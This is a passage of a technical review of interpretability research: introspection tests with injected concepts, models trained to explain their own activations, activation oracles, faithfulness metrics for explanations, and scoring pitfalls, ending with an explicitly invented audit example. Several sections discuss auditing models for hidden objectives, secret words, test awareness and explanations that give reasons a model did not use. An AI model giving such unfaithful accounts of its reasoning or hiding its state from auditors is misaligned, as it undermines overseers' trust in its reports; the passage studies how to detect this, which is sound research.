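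Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether models can tell an injection from an unusual prompt. In their gaslight condition, the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept, but nobody edits its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B had both reproduced Lindsey's pattern of some detections and very few false alarms, but they often classified the gaslight prompts as injections too. They may have done this because they had no better option, so the researchers added an option for manipulation through the text. The models still couldn't reliably separate the two, even though the manipulation was written in the prompt.

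The failure suggests that these models detect irregularity in general. But as Singh and colleagues acknowledge, a model could notice that a concept was unusually active without knowing how it got there, so these models may still have some access to their own states. They also couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used.

### Why a denial is weak evidence

A model may have detected the injection even if it reports nothing unusual. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues applied the output layer to Qwen's intermediate activations and found that "yes" became very likely around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then much less likely in the last two or three layers.

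*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces a possible cause of Gemma 3 27B's reports that it detects injected vectors. One group of features keeps the model's default answer at "No". Features in earlier layers respond to many different injected vectors and suppress that group, which allows the model to report a detection. The version without chat training lacks this mechanism and claimed to detect an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one.

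Training a model to prefer some replies over others gave it the ability to distinguish injections from controls, but probably also taught it to deny having internal states. When Macar and colleagues removed a direction associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. A denial can therefore reflect how developers trained the model to talk about itself.

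### Training a model to explain itself

Researchers can also train a model to explain itself, rather than rely on abilities it already has. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), a different group from the creators of PersonaQA, did this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They used standard interpretability methods to get the correct answers to three kinds of question about a target model, then trained an explainer model to produce those answers. They kept the target fixed, so a model "explaining itself" here means a fine-tuned copy explaining the original.

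For one kind of question, the explainer must say which inputs activate a feature. It receives the feature's direction as if it were a word in its prompt, and learns to write the feature's existing label. If the explainer's vectors have a different number of dimensions from the target's, a linear map converts between them. The researchers trained explainers on features of Llama-3.1-8B, then tested them on new features, whole activations and differences between two activations.

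For new features, a judge model compared the description with the existing label. For the other two, the score was the usual correlation between predicted and real activity, multiplied by 100.

| Explainer | New features | Whole activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, map starts random | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
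| Llama-3.1-70B, map trained in advance | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without explainer training (SelfIE) | 40.1 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |

The target explains its own internals much better than Qwen or the far larger Llama explains them, especially on whole activations. Even without training, the target beats both models on whole activations, although its score is for the best of five attempts. The target also needs less training data than Qwen. With 0.8% of the training features, it reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, while Qwen reached 24% to 66% of its own final scores, which were lower.

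Like the labels they learn from, the explainers' descriptions cover when a feature is active and not what it does to the output.

The other two kinds of question are about causes. In one, the explainer predicts how Qwen3-8B's output will change when researchers patch in an activation from another sentence. A copy of Qwen predicted the exact result 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for a trained Llama-3.1-8B. In the other, Qwen answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a hint such as "Hint: A", and the explainer predicts what Qwen would answer without the hint. The copy was right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama.

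Without this training, Qwen was right on 8.9% of the hint questions. It predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that the hint affected the answer in about half. A model without this training can therefore be badly wrong about its own reasons, even when the cause is simple and visible in the prompt.

### Self-access or a shared representation space

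Li, Guo and colleagues interpret the target's advantage as privileged access, which they define as a model's ability to learn to explain itself better than other models can. (Earlier sections used "privileged information" more narrowly, for facts that prompting can't reveal.) Singh and colleagues reply that the advantage follows from the architecture. A model already works with its own vectors, whereas another model must first learn to translate them, so the advantage doesn't require a special process for self-examination.

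The two groups mostly disagree about what the advantage means. Li, Guo and colleagues themselves suggest that similar activations make an explainer better, and their table supports this. Llama-3-8B explains the target as well as the target explains itself, despite being a different model. Training the translation in advance also raises the 70-billion-parameter model's score on whole activations from 12.6 to 33.8. The remaining gap could come from an imperfect translation or from something only the target can do.

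The objection doesn't apply to the hint questions, because the explainer receives only text. But a copy of Qwen can work out how Qwen would answer without the hint by trying the question itself, while Llama has to guess which mistakes Qwen would make. Singh and colleagues make this point about earlier work in which models predicted their own behaviour. They accept that such a simulation gives a model information an outsider lacks, but it doesn't require the model to represent its own internal states.

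To tell these explanations apart, a researcher could fine-tune one copy of a model (A) on the claim that Alice is Canadian and another (B) on the claim that she is Finnish. The researcher then trains an explainer from each copy, using activations from both copies but no questions about Alice. The researcher also checks that A and B still represent ordinary text in nearly the same way. The table shows what A's explainer would output about Alice's country.

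| Source of the advantage | Given A's activation | Given B's activation |
|---|---|---|
| Shared representation space | "Canada" | "Finland" |
| Knowledge in the explainer's weights | "Canada" | "Canada" |
| Special access to its own states | "Canada" | No reliable answer |

The researcher would need many such facts and the reverse test with B's explainer. A failure to read B's activations might just mean that fine-tuning had changed how B represents Alice, so the researcher should also test whether an explainer trained from the original model can read them.

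For this kind of question, existing results favour the view that explanations work because the explainer shares a representation space with the model it explains. Activation oracles trained on an original model could read secrets from fine-tuned copies of it. For some secret-word models, an oracle made from a model with the same secret did much worse than one made from the original.

### Comparing an answer with its stated reason

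Users ask a model why it gave an answer more often than they ask what its activations contain. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2025) tests a model's explanations of its answers by checking whether the answer and the explanation depend on the same parts of the network.

Suppose the model has to say whether "He drank a cup of gravel" makes sense. It answers no and explains that people can't drink gravel. The test then has these steps:

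1. Run the model on the original sentence and save all its activations.
2. Replace "gravel" with "coffee", which should reverse the answer, and record how likely the original answer becomes.
3. Repeat the run with "coffee", but patch in the saved activation at one token and one layer.
4. Do the same for every layer and for every token from the replaced word onwards.

The effect of the activation at token i and layer l on an output y is

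effect(i, l) = p(y with the saved activation patched in) − p(y without it)

The effects on the answer form a table of numbers, C_a, with a row for each token and a column for each layer. The researchers make a second table, C_e, for the explanation by averaging the effects over its words. Their measure, Causal Faithfulness, is the cosine similarity of the two:

CaF = (C_a · C_e) / (‖C_a‖ ‖C_e‖)

If three activations have effects of 0.6, 0.2 and 0 on the answer, and 0.3, 0.1 and 0 on the explanation, CaF is 1 because the proportions match. If the effects on the explanation are 0, 0.1 and 0.3 instead, CaF is 0.1.

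Yeo and colleagues applied the measure to six Gemma 2 models, with 100 examples per task.

| Task | 2B | 2B chat | 9B | 9B chat | 27B | 27B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Spotting illogical statements | −0.06 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.51 |

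The chat versions score higher in every case, and Yeo and colleagues conclude that chat training makes explanations more faithful. However, the prompts for the models without chat training included three worked examples, while those for the chat models included none, which could explain some of the difference.

A larger problem with using CaF to measure faithfulness is that it compares where the answer and the explanation get their information, but doesn't test whether the explanation is true of the model. "People can't drink gravel" and "gravel is too expensive to drink" probably both depend on the activations at "gravel", so both could score well even if only one gives the model's reason. A low score is also ambiguous, because a faithful explanation contains many words that the answer didn't need.

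Yeo and colleagues found that CaF rises with how plausible a judge model finds the explanations. They suggest that better models give explanations that are both more plausible and more faithful. But CaF would show the same pattern if it partly measured fluency or relevance, and they didn't test it on explanations known to be false.

### Tests that edit the input

Earlier tests changed the model's input text without looking inside the model. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, insert words that change the model's answer, then check whether the new explanation mentions them. An explanation that doesn't mention them has left out something that affected the answer. They also build new inputs from the reasons in an explanation and check whether the model gives the same answer.

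Failing the insertion test is useful evidence against an explanation, but passing it is only weak evidence for one. A model that repeats the whole question in every explanation always passes. In Yeo and colleagues' version, a model also passes if the inserted word doesn't change its answer, which happened in 10% to 70% of examples for the chat models. Those passes reflect how robust the answer is, not whether the explanation is faithful. More generally, these tests check whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, and a model can be consistent while giving a reason it didn't use.

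CC-SHAP, a method closer to CaF, estimates how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. The two measures can disagree sharply. On illogical statements, the 2B model without chat training scored 0.82 on CC-SHAP and −0.06 on CaF.

Yeo and colleagues argue that CC-SHAP is less reliable because it tests the model on unnatural combinations of words. When they replaced words to reverse the answer, activation patching rated the replaced words as more important than the rest in nearly 95% of cases, while CC-SHAP's method often didn't. But this comparison favours patching, which measures the effect of undoing exactly those replacements.

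### Testing the faithfulness measures

To find out which measure is right, researchers need explanations that they already know to be faithful or unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, create them by editing what a model believes. When asked whether Rihanna is a singer, one edited model should say no because she is a researcher, and another should say no because she is a lawyer. Each reason is faithful to one model and unfaithful to the other. The score for a measure is

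diagnosticity = share of pairs in which the faithful explanation scores higher

They tested seven measures on four tasks with two models, giving eight cases. No measure scored significantly above 0.5, the rate expected from guessing, in all eight, and none did on questions that need several steps of reasoning. The best measure, which checks whether paraphrasing a model's written reasoning changes its answer, scored significantly above 0.5 in five cases. CC-SHAP scored 0.90 on analogies with Gemma but 0.35 with Qwen.

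The input-editing test's score of 0.000 throughout overstates how badly it performed. The test gives only a pass or a fail, so the two explanations often tie, and a tie counts as a failure. Ties can lower scores substantially. For example, on fact-checking with Qwen, a measure that replaces the model's written reasoning with dots scored 0.008 as a pass/fail test and 0.824 when it used the change in the answer's probability.

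Some failures may also be due to the edits. Zaman and Srivastava made most of them by putting the false fact in the prompt, then checked whether each edited model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the other one. For analogies, the edited models did so less than half the time, so low scores on that task may not reflect flaws in the measures.

They didn't test CaF, but their method would suit it. One could use CaF to score "she is a researcher" and "she is a lawyer" on the model that believes Rihanna is a researcher. CaF should give the first a higher score, but both explanations depend on the activations at "Rihanna", so it may not distinguish them.

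## Comparing the measures across methods

The tests so far address three questions: whether an explanation depends on the activation, whether it adds anything to the input text, and whether the target model uses what the explanation describes. The table labels these questions "depends", "adds" and "used".

"Run" means at least one study discussed so far applied the test to that method. "Partly" means a study tried something close to it. "Open" means the test would make sense but none of these studies tried it. "N/a" means the method lacks something the test needs.

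| Method | Swap, remove or inject | Text-only baseline | Different knowledge | Reconstruction | Editing one claim | Checking with a probe | Testing effects on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Question answered* | Depends | Adds | Adds | Depends | Depends | None alone | Used |
| Patching-based | Partly | Run | Run | n/a | n/a | Run | Open |
| Question-answering oracle | Run | Run | Run | n/a | n/a | Run | Run |
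| NLA | Run | Run | Run | Run | Run | Run | Run |
| Probe | Run | Open | Run | n/a | n/a | n/a | Run |
| Self-explanation | Run | Run | Open | n/a | n/a | Partly | Run |
| Feature label | Run | n/a | Open | n/a | n/a | Open | Run |

Only NLAs come with a reconstructor, so two of the columns are nearly empty. A researcher could train a reconstructor on an oracle's answers, but an answer such as "Canada" leaves out most of what an activation holds, so even a correct answer would score badly. Probes alone don't answer any of the three questions because they show only that information is present. For feature labels, the first column refers to the random-network control.

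### Why scores from different columns can't be ranked

The same descriptions can do very well on one test and badly on another. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, the natural language autoencoder's (NLA's) descriptions always scored higher than descriptions of other conversations, but often scored lower than versions of themselves with one false claim. Neither result measures the NLA's accuracy. Šekrst and Geld likewise point out that the same sentence can pass a reconstruction test and fail an intervention test.

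A high score doesn't always mean that a verbalizer is faithful. Li and colleagues gave a verbalizer facts that the target model had never learned, so a faithful verbalizer should have done no better than guessing.

Zhao and colleagues removed some of these problems by running every method under one protocol in their test on short texts. With the Llama activations, their own two-step system came first, and an activation oracle (0.423) and SelfIE (0.120) both scored between LatentQA and Patchscopes. But the judge compared the answers with the source text, so the ranking measures how well the methods recover input, which is what the two-step system is built to do.

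The ranking could differ greatly on a test of the target's own knowledge. Li and colleagues tried a similar two-step method, with a simpler inverter, on their invented people. The method answered at most 5% of the questions about any attribute when they shuffled the facts, and none when the names and facts were all invented. Similarly, LatentQA beats the activation oracle in Zhao and colleagues' comparison, but Karvonen and colleagues got their best results from the oracle's broader training data in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. Most of those tasks required information that the text didn't contain.

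### Counting any success among many attempts

Scores can also change with the counting rule. Patchscopes, for example, gets credit in Li and colleagues' tests if any of its 32 outputs, one per layer, contains the answer. If each output has a chance p of containing the answer by luck, and the n outputs are independent, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each guess has a 10% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of 32 independent guesses is right is 1 − 0.9³², or about 97%. By this measure, a verbalizer that ignored the activation and guessed among ten countries would get nearly every question right.

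Real outputs are correlated because they all come from the same activation, prompt and weights. Patching into layer 12 probably has much the same effect as patching into layer 13, so a model that answers "soccer" for one will often answer "soccer" for the other. If all 32 outputs were identical, they would amount to one guess, and the chance of success would still be 10%. The true rate is somewhere between 10% and the rate for independent outputs, and it has to be measured.

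Li and colleagues estimated how often repeated guessing would succeed on the shuffled personas by asking an ordinary Llama model each question 32 times, without activations, and counting any correct answer. This model scored 0.19 on both favourite sports and board games, compared with 0.24 and 0.27 for Patchscopes. Their text-only baseline, with one attempt per question, had scored 0.03 and 0.00. A success rate of 0.7% per attempt would produce a score of about 0.19 after 32 independent attempts. They attribute the remaining gap between the ordinary model and Patchscopes to the ordinary model's longer answers, which often run past the scoring limit.

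However, repeated sampling from an ordinary model doesn't produce the same correlations as patching into different layers. A better correction is to patch another person's activation into the same 32 layers, apply the same rule, and subtract the result. Another option is to choose one layer using separate validation questions and score only that layer's output.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues count a transcript as test-aware if one token out of 50 is flagged. By the same arithmetic, this rule turned a 0.1% false-flag rate per token into about 5% per transcript. Requiring two flagged tokens would reduce this to about 0.1%, but it would miss awareness that appears only briefly.

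Even the one-token rule misses many responses where the NLA would mention testing at only a few tokens. If it would do so at 1% of a response's tokens, a random sample of 50 tokens has only about a 40% chance of including one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their rule arbitrary.

### String matching and judge models

Li and colleagues' search for the right word in the first 20 tokens takes little compute and needs no judge, but it penalises long-winded models and accepts accidental matches. Asked to complete "The company which developed", Patchscopes once continued with "4 Pro is a Sony exclusive", which contains the right answer, "Sony", but doesn't say who developed anything. Patchscopes with Ministral was also marked correct on a fact about an invented person because the answer happened to be part of a longer word.

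A language-model judge can avoid these mistakes, but researchers need to check it against people. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their test-awareness grader by hand on 186 descriptions and found 97% agreement, but that sample is too small to justify the 50-token rule. Even if the grader had made no false flags on 186 descriptions that didn't mention testing, its true false-flag rate could be as high as 1.6%, and at that rate it would flag more than half of unaware transcripts. The control transcripts are better evidence, because the grader flagged only 4% of them under the full rule.

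For the hidden-objective audit, two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the grader's rubric until the grader's verdicts matched theirs. They then used that rubric unchanged for every run. Because they tuned the rubric on those 22 reports, the match doesn't show how well the grader would match human judgments on new ones.

A judge can also favour a system trained on its verdicts. Qwen3-32B graded all the methods in Zhao and colleagues' comparison, and it had also supplied rewards for training their own system. Over four rounds of this training, the system's score on Llama activations rose from 0.458 to 0.608, but the share of its texts in which at least half of the four-token sequences were repeats also rose, from 0.6% to 28.4%. The improvement didn't come only from fitting Qwen3-32B's grading, though. With GPT-4.1-mini as judge, the system also recovered the intent of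 harmful requests better than verbalizers trained on questions and answers, and it invented patient names far less often.

Judges may also add their own inferences. To score secret words, Bazzani and Mossing show a judge the NLA's description and give it three guesses at the word. A description of tides and the night sky could therefore count as a success for "moon", although it would fail a test that requires the word itself.

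### Rewording the question

An oracle's score also depends on how the researcher words the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording questions moved scores by up to 10%. One of their rewordings changed "Why did the assistant answer with this?" to "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" The second question suggests an answer, so a better score on it may not mean that the oracle read more from the activation.

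Li and colleagues found that replacing a phrase in a question with a near-synonym can change LIT's answer. For a text about a New Zealand coin, LIT said that the "official currency" was the fifty-cent coin but that the "monetary unit" was the New Zealand dollar. Across four rewordings and all six tasks, its accuracy fell by only 0.044 on average, but one rewording lowered performance by as much as 60% on questions about where a food comes from.

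Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing several wordings in advance and reporting the spread of scores across them. For yes/no questions, Bauer and colleagues recommend AUC over accuracy because it is much less sensitive to wording and isn't affected by an oracle's tendency to answer "No".

### AObench

AObench, a set of eleven evaluations for oracles by Bauer and colleagues, is designed to make text inversion less useful. One evaluation gives the oracle activations from identical tokens in different contexts and checks whether its answers differ. An oracle that read only those tokens would fail, though it could still pass by recovering earlier text from the activations. In other evaluations, the oracle has to report a secret word, the numbers in a sum, or the answer the target would give if someone interrupted its reasoning. Others test for flattery, missing information and whether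 the target is about to backtrack.

In the vagueness evaluation, a judge decides whether a description of the target's reasoning is concrete, specific to the problem and possible to prove wrong. The hallucination score averages four evaluations, which test whether the oracle avoids answers that are obviously wrong for their context, names the right subject area, detects missing information, and predicts hidden numbers. An oracle can therefore get a bad hallucination score either because it invents things or because it can't do arithmetic from activations.

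Bauer and colleagues used the benchmark to test four changes to oracle training:

- They replaced the LatentQA questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a target's written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part but might be answerable from its activations.
- For the task of predicting nearby words, they used the target's own reasoning in place of web text.
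- They gave the oracle activations from five neighbouring layers.
- They doubled the strength at which activations enter the oracle.

Together, these changes raised the overall score, which is adjusted for guessing, from 0.244 to 0.435. Replacing the questions helped most, and that change alone raised the score to 0.310. Specificity rose from 0.076 to 0.205. Hallucination got worse at first, which Bauer and colleagues attribute to the oracle making more specific claims, but the hallucination score then improved from 68.8% to 84.6%. They describe the gains in capability as marginal and those in ease of use as substantial.

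They also warn that judges are noisy on open-ended answers. When they tried to train oracles on a judge's ratings, they struggled to get the judge to tell good answers from bad ones, even with a detailed rubric.

AObench doesn't fully settle whether oracles do better than a model that reads only the text. Early in the project, Bauer and colleagues trained a model on the same task but gave it the preceding text instead of the activations. It performed about as well as the oracle, although they don't consider this strong evidence.

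The oracle's score also depends on how many activations it receives. When it had to explain why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack, it averaged 1.26 out of 5 with only the last token's activation and 2.10 with the last 50. With about 20 activations, it matched the score of Qwen reading the full text, and with 50 it scored higher. A study that used only one activation would have found the oracle worse than this text baseline.

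### How confident an oracle should be

Auditors also need to know which answers to trust. A confidence score is calibrated if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Federico Torrielli, Peter Schneider-Kamp and Lukas Galke Poech compared five confidence measures on four oracles for Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. They used the secret-word game, with 20 possible words and 6,000 samples for each measure and oracle.

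The table gives the range across the four oracles. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. AUC measures how well confidence separates correct from incorrect answers.

| Measure of confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer word | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
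| Number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Choice among the 20 listed words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

The numbers the oracles write are uninformative. The oracle for Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time. But the probability it assigns to the reply "very high" to the same question is informative, so the number it writes doesn't reflect its internal uncertainty.

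Scoring the 20 listed words works best. The researchers compute the probability the oracle gives each word, rescale these probabilities so that they add up to 1, and take the word with the highest. This helps because in free text, a word outside the list can be more probable than the right one. Suppose the right word is "moon", and the oracle gives it a probability of 0.10, the other 19 listed words 0.05 in total, and "secret", which isn't on the list, 0.50 (invented numbers). In free text, its most likely answer is "secret", which is wrong. Among the 20 listed words, "moon" has the highest probability, at 0.10/0.15, or 67%.

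The results fit this explanation. At least 98% of the incorrect free-text answers named none of the 20 words, and using the list recovered the right word in 32% to 48% of those cases. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* had already reported better results with multiple-choice questions, but on a much smaller sample.

An auditor searching for an unknown goal has no such list of candidate answers, and if the list omitted the right answer, a wrong one would still rank first. For free text, Torrielli and colleagues recommend measuring agreement among 20 samples. Five secret words with known answers are enough to choose how random the sampling should be. Bauer and colleagues tested a similar filter on a secret-word task where 46.6% of answers were right. Keeping only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed raised accuracy to 94.3% but left only 19.4%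 of the cases.

### Confidence doesn't reveal the source

A calibrated answer may not depend on the activation h. If 80% of the hockey players in a test set are Canadian, an oracle that always answers "Canada" with 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated but never uses h. An oracle that recovers the word "hockey" and guesses from it could be equally well calibrated.

The secret-word game avoids this problem because the word isn't in the text, and an oracle without activations could be right at most one time in 20. In other tasks, an auditor can swap the activation and measure the oracle's confidence in the same answer again. If its confidence in "Canada" is 0.80 with Alice's activation and 0.78 with Keiko's, the difference between the two activations accounts for almost none of that confidence. Even a large drop could come from text the oracle recovered from the activation, so the auditor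 would still need a text-only baseline.

### An audit from the cheapest test to the most expensive

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an oracle can report the nationality that a chatbot associates with a person. All the numbers here are invented. The chatbot has read biographies of 400 people, 40 from each of ten countries. For 200 of them, the auditor writes a sentence with a clue to the person's nationality, such as a sport. For the other 200, the sentence has no clue, as in "Alice closed the door and sat down". The auditor fixes the wording of the question in advance and scores the oracle on choosing one of the ten countries, so a random guess is right 10% of the time.

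The swap test takes the least work because the auditor only has to run the oracle again, with each activation swapped for one from a person from a different country. Next, an outside model that hasn't read the biographies answers from the sentences alone. The auditor then trains a probe on activations from 2,000 other people whose countries are known.

| Source of the answer | Sentences with a clue | Sentences without a clue |
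|---|---|---|
| Oracle with the real activation | 74% | 31% |
| Oracle with a swapped activation | 3% | 8% |
| Outside model reading the sentence | 72% | 12% |
| Probe on the real activation | 80% | 44% |

The oracle depends on the activation in both groups of sentences. When the sentences contain a clue, any advantage it has over the outside model could be due to chance, so the auditor sets them aside. On the sentences without a clue, the oracle beats the outside model by 19 percentage points. The probe does even better, so a wrong answer from the oracle doesn't mean that the activation lacks information about the country.

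The fourth test takes little computing time, but the auditor has to find situations in which nationality matters. In 50 sentences that end "handed over her passport, which was issued by", the auditor replaces the chatbot's activation at the last word with one from the same sentence about a person from another country. The chatbot then names the other person's country in 34 cases. When the other person is from the same country, the answer changes in only 2 cases, so the chatbot uses nationality to complete the passport sentence. In 50 sentences about closing a door, the two kinds of replacement change the story equally often, so the chatbot apparently doesn't use nationality there.

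The oracle began as a copy of the chatbot, so it might still recover only the name "Alice" from the activations and supply the country from its own weights. To test this, the auditor rewrites the biographies of 100 people from the no-clue group with new countries and fine-tunes a copy of the chatbot on them. This step takes the most work because it requires thousands of new texts and a training run. The auditor first confirms that the altered chatbot gives the new countries when asked. The unchanged oracle then reads the altered chatbot's activations and names the new country for 26 people and the original one for 11, where guessing would give about 10 of each. The oracle never learned the new countries, so the correct answers beyond those expected from guessing must come from the chatbot.

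The auditor can report that the oracle reads some people's nationality from the chatbot's activations. The evidence about any one person is weaker, because the oracle is wrong about 69% of the 200 people in the no-clue group. Its confidence was at least 0.8 for only 25 of them, and it was right for 20 of those 25. Its confidence in "Canada" for Alice was 0.35, so the auditor leaves her out of the report.
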